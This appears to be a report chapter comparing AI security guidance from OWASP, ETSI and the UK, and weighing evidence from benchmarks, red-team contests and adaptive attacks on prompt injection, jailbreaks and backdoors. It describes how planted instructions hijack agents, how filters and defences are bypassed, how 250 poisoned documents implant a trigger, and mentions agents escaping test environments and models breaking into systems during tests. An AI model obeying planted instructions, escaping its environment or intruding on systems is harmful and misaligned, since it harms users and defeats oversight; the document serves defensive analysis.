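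Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's ranking although the records contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes the small number to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block the attack that few successes reach a database. That may be partly true, but the number would also be small if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed. Vulnerability databases also suit flaws that a supplier can patch, and nobody can patch a model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in a document. Prompt injection's ranking therefore depends much more on practitioners' judgement than on the records.

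The project leads tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

### Excessive agency, from description to control

Suppose the employer lets the company chatbot send emails so that it can pass difficult questions to the personnel department. Because it is easier, the software firm gives the chatbot a full mail account that can write to any address. If a supplier's document contains a planted instruction to send out payroll files, the chatbot can follow it. OWASP would call the unrestricted mail account "excessive agency" and the planted instruction "prompt injection".

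The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, has a more technical catalogue of threats and controls, more than 200 pages long. Its first relevant control is least model privilege, which here means that the chatbot can email only the personnel department. The second is oversight, such as a person who approves each email. The AI Exchange also warns developers not to put a generative model in charge of access. Ordinary software should check the address, because the wording of a document can't change the rule it applies. The last control is a log of the chatbot's actions.

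If the chatbot can email only the personnel department, a successful attack produces only a strange email to that department. The restriction also helps when the chatbot misunderstands an honest request, so the AI Exchange recommends such controls against both mistakes and manipulation.

Approval by a person is probably the weakest of these controls in daily use. The Japan Network Security Association, an industry body, covers the problem in *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* ("Basics of AI security for chief information security officers", 2026). The presentation cites Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users who approve nearly every request may not read the next one closely.

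### A separate list for agents

The project leads limit the Top 10 to models that work as one component of an application. For models that can call tools, keep a memory between sessions and trigger further events, they refer developers to a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) published it in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 contributors. The division is awkward because excessive agency, third on the first list, also concerns systems that act. The software firm needs both lists once its chatbot can send an email.

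FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows that the risks on the second list include goal hijacking, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and abuse of people's trust in agents. In a goal hijack, the attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so a whole series of actions goes wrong instead of one answer. LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* lists several ways to do this, including prompt injection, deceptive tool results and forged messages from another agent. Chatbots have the same weakness, but agents give the attacker more places to plant instructions.

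In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to help companies enforce limits on an agent while it is running (OWASP, 2026). The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* now lists the forging of structured messages between agents, which had no separate entry in the 2025 contents.

### From joint guidelines to a European standard

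Public agencies began publishing a different kind of document, which sets out duties instead of ranking risks. In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies published joint guidelines on developing AI securely, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The agencies argued that people who use an AI component can rarely see or judge the risks inside it, so its provider should take responsibility for their security. They also said that a provider that can't remove a risk should tell users about it and advise them on safe use.

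The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on those guidelines. The voluntary code has 13 principles covering a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. In a 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the government's plan, though they were not a random sample of the industry.

The government wrote the code partly as a draft for ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology. ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the code. On 8 December ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI's *A world first*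 (2026) says bodies from over 30 European countries helped gather comments on the text.

ETSI says the standard supports the cybersecurity provisions of the AI Act, but following it gives a provider the presumption of conformity only if the standard is listed in the Official Journal for that purpose.

### Who does what

ETSI divides the work among three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it in their organisation, and data custodians control the data it needs. For the company chatbot, the AI laboratory and the software firm are developers. The employer is both the system operator and the custodian of its internal documents. The table lists the main requirements for each role.

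| Stage | Developer | System operator | Data custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Assess risks before building, design the system to withstand attacks, report threats it can't resolve | Manage risks, limit the system's permissions, pass warnings on to users | Check that the system's purpose suits the sensitivity of its training data |
| Development | Separate development from other work, record the sources of public training data, test before release | Justify the use of poorly documented components, test before deployment | Keep an inventory of data and protect it |
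| Deployment | Give the operator the information it needs | Tell users how the system handles their data and how it may fail | – |
| Maintenance | Supply security updates where possible | Deliver the updates, log what the system and its users do | – |
| End of life | Delete data and settings securely | Delete data and settings securely | Take part in the disposal |

Some of these duties are meant to counter particular attacks. Developers often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so ETSI recommends that they record the address of each web page they copied and when they copied it. They can then check whether they used a page that is later reported as poisoned. Developers must also publish a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each model component they release. A buyer who compared hashes would have noticed a doctored copy like the one Mithril Security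 uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023. Comparing hashes would not reveal a backdoor that the developer planted before calculating the hash.

Prompt injection falls under the duty to report threats that a developer can't resolve. The laboratory must warn the software firm, which must warn the employer, who must warn employees. This chain of warnings resembles the security data sheet that the consumer association NACS proposed in Japan. A warning doesn't prevent an attack through a doctored document, but it gives the employer a good reason to keep payroll files where the chatbot can't access them.

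The standard is weaker on models escaping their environments, a kind of failure that made news in 2026. ETSI requires separate environments for development, and the main reason it gives is to keep private training data inside them. The standard has no provision specifically about a model getting out, as OpenAI's agents did seven months after ETSI adopted it.

### "Shall" and "should"

The UK code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the ETSI standard keeps the distinction. A company can therefore claim to follow the standard while ignoring every "should". For example, operators must log what their system does, but analysing the logs is only recommended. Some of the companies that Claude models broke into in 2026 did not notice, and keeping logs without reading them would not have helped.

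Testing has a similar gap. Developers must test a system before releasing it, but hiring independent testers and sharing the results with operators are only recommendations. An employer could buy its chatbot from a firm that meets every requirement and never learn how the chatbot performed in the tests.

It is unclear how much protection ETSI requires. Developers and operators must make sure that their systems can "withstand" adversarial attacks, with no exception for attacks that nobody knows how to stop. Yet ETSI also concedes that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after companies apply the controls, and it lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. Businesses normally make decisions this way, but it works badly when other people suffer the harm. If the payroll files leak, the employees lose their privacy, though their employer decided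 how much protection to pay for.

### Protecting AI and preventing its misuse

The ETSI standard would do little about the employee who uses the chatbot to write phishing emails. Under the standard, developers and operators should tell users which uses they prohibit, and the logs might provide evidence of misuse afterwards. Its other provisions mostly protect the system and its data.

JNSA's chart of the whole field separates protecting AI systems ("Security for AI") from preventing people from using AI for harm ("AI Misuse / Abuse Security"). The chart also has boxes for the use of AI for defence, attacks that AI carries out, AI safety, and the safe use of AI at work. The working group behind it had found its discussions of AI security fruitless because members lacked a clear shared model of the subject.

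The separation helps a company assign work. Its security staff can defend the chatbot against outsiders, but someone else may have to decide what employees are allowed to do with it and how closely to watch them. The separation is less useful for classifying attacks. JNSA files prompt injection under protecting AI but describes it as a way to misuse AI. Another JNSA chart matches ordinary users with tests for harmful or biased answers, malicious users with the OWASP Top 10, and hackers with conventional IT security. None of these groups fits the supplier who hides instructions in a document very well, since that supplier neither uses the chatbot nor breaks into a computer.

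JNSA's advice on cyberattacks focuses on basics such as stronger logins, a plan for handling AI incidents and an inventory of the tools that staff build with agents. These keep intruders out of an employee's conversations, but an attacker can use a doctored document without logging in. JNSA's warning about document search is more useful for the chatbot. When a company copies files into a store that a chatbot can search, the original access rules may not be copied with them. Anyone who asks the chatbot might then be able to see a payroll file that only three managers could open before, without any attack.

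Misuse is a larger concern for the companies that make the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the risks of these models, including their potential to help people carry out biological and cyber attacks. The forum has published guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. The Coalition for Secure AI, which many of the same companies launched in 2024, focuses on protecting AI systems, for instance by securing the supply chain for models and software.

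Sharing threat information among competitors is valuable because an attacker blocked by one company can move to another. But customers and outside researchers see only what the members choose to publish. Membership is also weak evidence of a company's own precautions, since three of the forum's four founders reported in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

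### Should industry write its own guidance?

Speed is a strong argument for industry guidance. OWASP had a list of risks for agents in December 2025. Three months later, Japan's technical guideline still left agents out, and the EU's harmonised standards were running late. Industry guidance also goes into more detail than a law reasonably can. A legislator can require "appropriate" protection, but engineers who have repaired hijacked chatbots are better placed to explain that the model shouldn't control its own permissions.

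The guidance's most obvious weakness is that nobody has to follow it. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 Top 10 in the first 48 hours, which shows interest but not how many companies changed anything. Buyers can put some pressure on suppliers to comply. The AI Standards Hub expects organisations to cite the ETSI standard in their supplier requirements and to use it when gathering audit evidence. This works for a government department or a large bank, but much less well for a small employer, which has to accept a big laboratory's standard terms.

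The second objection is that the guidance comes from people with a stake in it. ETSI's April specification listed documents by Google, Cisco, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI among the references "necessary" for applying it. ETSI moved them all to optional background reading in the December standard. That was sensible, since a company should not need a competitor's policy document to follow a public standard.

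OWASP also depends on companies that sell security products. Its announcement of the 2026 Top 10 introduces four new sponsors and quotes the head of one, WitnessAI, praising the Agent Control Standard. Security vendors benefit from alarming guidance, whereas developers benefit from lenient guidance. These interests may partly offset each other, but neither group represents the employees whose payroll files are at stake.

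Excluding interested parties would be worse, because they include many of the people who have seen real attacks. A more useful approach is to have many contributors, publish the drafts and check opinions against evidence. OWASP began doing the last of these when it gave incident records a quarter of the weight. The objection to interested parties is also weaker for the ETSI standard, since British public agencies wrote the texts it came from. It is stronger when industry text becomes part of rules with legal effect. The AI Exchange reports that it has contributed 50 pages to the standards for the EU's AI Act and 70 pages to an international standard on AI security.

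Neither OWASP nor ETSI sets a pass mark, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. A single number would make little sense for both a film recommender and a hospital's chatbot. OWASP's approach also reduces the need for one. For example, whether a company chatbot can send email to strangers is a yes-or-no check that an auditor can make without measuring how easily someone could fool the model. LatticeFlow goes further and links each control to evaluations that a system can pass or fail, although a buyer then depends on one vendor's tests. ETSI is addressing the gap with a companion document on assessing conformity, which techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described as still in development.

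The payroll manager's chatbot needs both the payroll files and email to do its job, so an attack can succeed even when its permissions are correct. Yes-or-no checks are therefore not enough. The employer has to decide how often it will accept a successful attack, and none of these documents will help with that decision.

### The five points

| Point | OWASP lists and AI Exchange | UK code and ETSI standard |
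|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Anyone who builds or runs AI applications, voluntarily | Developers, system operators and data custodians, voluntarily |
| Against which attacker | Anyone who can reach the system's inputs, data, suppliers or tools | Whatever attackers each organisation identifies, including those who use AI-specific attacks |
| To protect what | The system, its data and whatever it can act on | The system, its data and its end-users |
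| To what level | Not stated, but a fooled model should not be able to break anything important | "Withstand" attacks, with controls that suit the organisation's tolerance for risk |
| Shown by what evidence | None required | Documentation, logs and security tests, preferably by independent testers |

ETSI is unclear about people outside the organisation. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. Taken literally, this excludes an honest job applicant whom a CV tool ranks too low because a rival hid instructions in a CV. The applicant isn't an end-user, because they don't use the tool, and isn't an affected entity, because the ranking affects them directly. The definition is probably a drafting error, but the UK code contains the same words, and ETSI kept them in its revision.

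## Can testing show that a system resists attack?

To decide how many successful attacks on its payroll chatbot to accept, an employer needs to know how often attacks succeed. A software firm can offer three kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that testers run against many models and score in the same way. In red teaming, attackers focus on one system and adapt as they learn what works. A mathematical guarantee, also called a certificate, proves that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. The EU requires red teaming of the most advanced models and Japan recommends it, but neither asks for a mathematical guarantee.

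### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to hijack the chatbot and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent, and a higher success rate would make it even lower. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n attempts without a success give the same confidence that the rate is below 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 such attempts to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

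The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attackers will make attempts of the same kind. Tests seldom meet either condition. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, includes a test of agents that browse the web. Testers planted attacks in 110 simulated environments and made ten attempts in each. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, which would put the success rate below 0.3 per cent if the attempts were independent. But attempts in the same environment have a lot in common, and counting each environment only once raises the limit to 2.7 per cent. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so the result is weak evidence about attacks designed for Fable 5.1.

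A system that resists attack in one setting may not resist it in another. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed when the model worked as a programming agent in a restricted environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, single attempts succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, 98 per cent of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts, so some tasks evidently resisted much better than others.

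Test results also depend on which attacks the testers try. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by combining publicly known techniques at random, and experts guided the other 500. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random attacks produced 18 universal jailbreaks (1.8 per cent) and the expert-guided attacks produced 231 (46 per cent). The expert-guided success rate was about 25 times as high, so a tester who ran only the random attacks would have greatly underestimated the weakness.

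FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,000 random attacks imply that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of random combinations would be universal jailbreaks on either model. The same calculation doesn't work for experts' attacks, because experts don't choose their ideas at random.

### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is easy to repeat and lets buyers compare models if developers all use the same one. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 and found that they reported different tests of prompt injection. In December the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs its own benchmarks on each new model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers using hidden instructions, given 15 attempts, succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's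 Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, though it is developing benchmarks with Nvidia, and Anthropic uses its attack software.

A gap that wide is informative even if the exact figures aren't, but a small gap can come from the scoring method. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for instructions hidden in what an agent reads, a language model counted 19.6 per cent of attack runs as having compromised the agent, while simple programmed checks counted 15.4 per cent.

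Benchmarks also go out of date. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. By September the same model's rate was 4.8 per cent. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the setup had changed in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that attackers had improved while the model stayed the same.

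Many older benchmarks send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. Cisco tested 15 commercial models this way and in longer conversations, where an attacker can rephrase a refused request. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7 per cent of single messages and 24.7 per cent of conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate was lower in conversations, at 30.9 per cent compared with 64.9 per cent for single messages. A buyer who ranked the models by single messages would therefore get the order wrong. Settings matter too, since turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026),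 Cisco found no public benchmark or model documentation that showed this kind of difference.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers of defences, like those of old benchmarks, have often tested against attacks that were too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The new tests tailored attacks to each defence, using programs that learned from their failures and an online contest with more than 500 people, and all twelve defences failed.

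| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra or repeated instructions keep the model on the user's task | Above 95 per cent for all three tested |
| Training | The model learns from examples of known attacks | 96 to 100 per cent |
| Filtering | A second model looks for attacks | 71 per cent for one filter, above 90 per cent for three |
| Hidden checks | The system runs a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Up to 95 per cent for one; attackers got round the other in every trial |

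Attacks on one of the training defences had a reported success rate of 2 per cent on a standard benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent in the same setting. Their study shows what a determined attacker can do with plenty of computing power and many attempts, so it doesn't predict how often an average attacker would succeed. They also mostly tested one defence at a time. They still think filters are worth having because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

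They also conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust. A tester can only try hard to break it and fail. The strength of that evidence depends on the effort behind it, so a report of failed attacks should state how long the testers spent, how many attempts they made and whether they knew how the defence worked.

In one part of the study, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the human contestants collectively in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a re-creation of a public contest, compared with 13 per cent for people. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports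 that only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 3.8 per cent of a stronger set of injections still succeed.

Training on more attacks doesn't always make a system more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH trained two versions of the same small model to resist attacks, each with a different attack program. One version was trained on 7,132 successful attacks and the other on 4,282. New attacks then hijacked the first version in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. A supplier's claim to have tested its product against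 thousands of attacks may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

### Public competitions

Companies and governments also pay the public to attack models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several laboratories. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Every model broke its rules at least once in each of the 44 tasks. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for messages typed directly to the agent.

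A later contest covered only hidden instructions, and counted an attack only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so even the strongest kept failing as attacks continued. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of this contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan also relaunched its arena in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for the largest contest so far, held in November.

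| Competition | Models | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, spring 2025 | 22 | 1.8 million | 62,000 (3.4 per cent) |
| Hidden instructions, late 2025 | 13 | 272,000 | 8,648 (3.2 per cent) |
| November 2026 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 (2.8 per cent) |

The overall rates have hardly moved in twenty months, but models may still have become safer. The tasks, prizes and rules changed, and contestants probably give up on tasks they can't solve and look for ones they can. Even within one contest, the rate depends on whether successes are divided by attempts or by sessions. The 2025 competition's average was 12.7 per cent when the organisers divided by sessions.

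The contests also give attackers advantages that most criminals lack. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A supplier who hides instructions in an invoice normally has to guess both. But the contestants had only one turn, so they could not build on the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use.

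Competitions are better at showing which weaknesses models share. In the late-2025 contest, the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Using one company's model to check another's therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Models' general ability was only weakly linked to their resistance in the contest, and the link may have been due to chance.

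### A stronger attacker on current models

Anthropic's September system card shows most clearly how much a score depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an attack program called Shade on 40 programming tasks, and Shade made 200 attempts on each task against the latest Claude models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. Some runs also used probes, which inspect incoming material for signs of hidden instructions.

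| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Shade practised on the same tasks it was scored on. A real attacker rarely has a copy of the target system to practise on, and repeated failures may lead to detection. But a criminal who buys the same product as the employer can practise on that. The ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also reversed under the stronger attacker, so the earlier test was misleading even as a comparison of the two models.

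The card also shows one safeguard apparently undermining another. Fable 5.1 has a filter against misuse for hacking, and the software passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64 per cent of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 3/n rule would put Fable 5.1's failure rate at about 0.1 per cent or less, but the requests it answered weren't a random sample, because the filter had removed the ones it flagged. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

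Testers would have missed this if they had examined Fable 5.1 without its filter. Tests of a model alone are therefore a poor substitute for tests of the system that customers use. Results for Anthropic's system also may not apply to a chatbot that an employer builds on the same model, since that chatbot may not get all of Anthropic's protections.

### Poisoned training data

Red teaming is much less useful for finding a backdoor, because testers don't know the trigger. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, testers could make millions of attempts without hitting it.

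Planting a backdoor takes less text than researchers used to think. They had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more clean text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

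A rule that limited doubtful material to 0.1 per cent of the training data would therefore offer little protection. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it would still allow roughly 600 times as much poisoned text as the attack needed.

The backdoor was harmless, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger than those tested. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect, though not at a predictable rate. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Because testing the finished model can't rule out such an attack, evaluators have to rely more on evidence about where the data came from.

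### A guarantee for small changes

A certificate covers every attack within a defined limit, including new ones. The best-known certification method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first exact version of its guarantee.

Take a photo of a stop sign and make many copies, adding random noise to every pixel of each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (the Greek letter sigma), so a larger σ means grainier copies. An ordinary classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, here "stop", and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for any change to the photo smaller than the radius

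R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ (read "phi inverse") turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is about 1.28 for pA = 0.9 and about −1.28 for pB = 0.1. If σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works because a small change to the photo shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that an attacker can change only a limited share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that would be easiest to fool among all those consistent with the observed votes, and showed that even it gives the same answer everywhere within the radius.

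Testers can't calculate pA exactly, so they estimate it from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. If all 300 noisy copies in a sample are classified as "stop", testers can be 95 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.99, which gives a radius of about 1.16. The sample is sound evidence here because the testers draw the noise at random and the theorem covers any change an attacker makes within that radius.

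Providing the guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier correctly classified 67 per cent of unaltered photos and guaranteed the right answer for 49 per cent up to a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3.0, it guaranteed the right answer for only 12 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered photos fell to 44 per cent.

The radius is also small compared with the changes an attacker can make to a road sign. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. A sticker covering a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel photo alters about 5,000 pixels. If it changes each by 100 steps, the change measures about 28 on the same scale, far outside a radius of 0.64.

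The certification method doesn't apply to persuasive sentences, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. A supplier who hides instructions in an invoice writes the whole document and can add as many paragraphs as they like, so the result isn't a small change to an honest invoice. A certificate that covered every paragraph a stranger might add would have to cover almost any text.

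*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes proofs that smoothing has limits and early work on certifying regions of other shapes. The 2026 results for chatbots and agents described above are all counts of attempts, not certificates. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2019 proof, later co-founded Gray Swan, which runs the public contests.

### The cost of refusing too much

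A chatbot that refuses every request is safe from hijacking but useless. Tests of resistance to attack therefore also need to measure how well the system handles legitimate requests.

A filter can block attacks well and still stop an agent from doing its work. In the study by Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, a filter called PromptGuard discarded any email or document it suspected, along with the information the agent needed. Under one kind of attack it blocked slightly more than the researchers' own method, but the agent completed only 16.19 per cent of users' tasks. An attacker who failed to steal any data could therefore still disrupt the user's work.

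False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the company chatbot reads 10,000 documents a month, of which 10 contain hidden instructions, and a filter catches 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest documents. It will flag about 10 attacks and 100 honest documents, so about ten in eleven warnings will be false, and staff will soon learn to ignore them. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested wrongly flagged harmless material more often than the other defences did, and stricter settings would have increased these errors.

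Better training can avoid some of the loss of usefulness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted prompt injection better than before without refusing harmless requests more often. The Waterloo team taught agents to check whether each action served the user's request, instead of giving up whenever something looked suspicious. When not under attack, their hardened model finished 64.95 per cent of tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the most vulnerable tasks. Both sets of results come from the developers of the methods.

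### Limiting what a hijacked system can do

The contests support OWASP's advice to build systems in which a fooled model can't break anything important. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from determining its actions. They reason that training alone can't be enough because one family of attacks works on so many models. Cisco drew a similar conclusion and advised companies to put protection outside the model.

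OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, offer an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. Limits in ordinary software could have prevented all three by refusing any price for an item below its cost to the seller and letting only the buyer cancel an order.

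One yes-or-no check of whether software enforces a rule gives stronger evidence of security than 3,000 failed attempts to persuade a model. The check comes close to the mathematical guarantee that language models lack, but it covers the software and not the model. The software can also have flaws, like the one that OpenAI's agents used to escape from their test.

As with the payroll manager's chatbot, permissions can't stop an attack that uses only actions the agent needs. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a planted message makes an email assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An assistant that couldn't mark emails as read or choose what to leave out of a summary would be of little use. The user could still limit the damage, for instance by having ordinary software list every message from important contacts.

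### Can a law require an "appropriate" level?

The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and ETSI's standard asks systems to "withstand" attacks. If no defence is complete, a sceptic can argue that such requirements are either impossible to meet or empty. Opus 5's failure rate can accurately be given as 3 per cent or 91 per cent, and the word "appropriate" doesn't settle which figure a regulator should use. A fixed pass mark might do harm, because companies choose their own tests and could pass by running an old list of attacks.

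People who defend the requirement can point to safes, which testers rate by how many minutes they hold out against someone with particular tools, even though no safe keeps out every burglar. FAR.AI measured models in much the same way, by how much it cost to find a universal jailbreak. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on the other two models. Developers of the weaker models can't say that nothing better is possible when competitors already do better.

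FAR.AI has turned this argument into a minimum standard, which lists publicly documented attacks that any leading model should withstand. It says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Cisco proposes triggers for further review instead of a pass mark. A developer would delay a release if the success rate of the most effective types of attack rose by more than three percentage points, and people would review any model whose results for single messages and for conversations differed by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models that Cisco tested exceeded the second limit.

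The defenders have the better case, as long as the requirement specifies the kind of attacker. "Appropriate" can then mean that a system withstands a team with stated skills, knowledge and time. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach to theft of model weights. An outside body could test every product against the same attackers, so that developers would no longer benefit from weak testing. It would have to keep the attacks private and update them often, because developers would soon train their systems against any published list.

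For the most serious harms, where one successful attack in 1,000 attempts would be intolerable, no test of a current language model gives enough assurance. That assurance has to come from limits on what the system can do.

The employer could have outside testers who know how the defences work attack the payroll manager's chatbot for a month, with every filter running as in daily use. The testers would report how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and how often the chatbot refused ordinary payroll requests. Separately, the mail software would block any recipient the manager hadn't approved. If the testers still got a payroll file out, the employer could disconnect the chatbot from email until the firm repaired it, and the manager would have to attach the files by hand.
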